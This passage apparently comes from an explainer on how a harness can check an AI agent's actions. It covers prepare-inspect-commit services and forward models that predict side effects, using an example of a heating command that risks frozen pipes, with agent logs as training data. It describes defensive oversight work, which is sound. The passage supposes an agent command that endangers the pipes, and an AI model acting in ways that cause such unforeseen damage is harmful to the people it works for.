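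Even then, a harness can sometimes observe an effect instead of predicting it. Mraz and colleagues propose that outside services let a harness prepare a change, inspect the result, and then either make it permanent or cancel it. But a harness can't test an email on its recipient this way, and a live database may be impossible to copy. In these cases, the agent needs a forward model to estimate what its action will do.

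A forward model can also estimate effects that the log never records. Given the weather forecast, it might predict the pipes' temperature with the heating on and with it turned down, and the difference would show the risk that the agent's command creates. It could also predict that the cleanup program will delete the temporary file at midnight anyway. But a model that leaves out the pipes won't predict the damage to them, like the robot's model that left out the far end of the box.

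The log can help train such a model because it pairs each command with the stored changes that followed and shows exactly when the agent was idle. Those idle periods could supply the examples of doing nothing that Wilkins and Stathis's method needs. To learn about the pipes, the model would also need temperature sensor readings.
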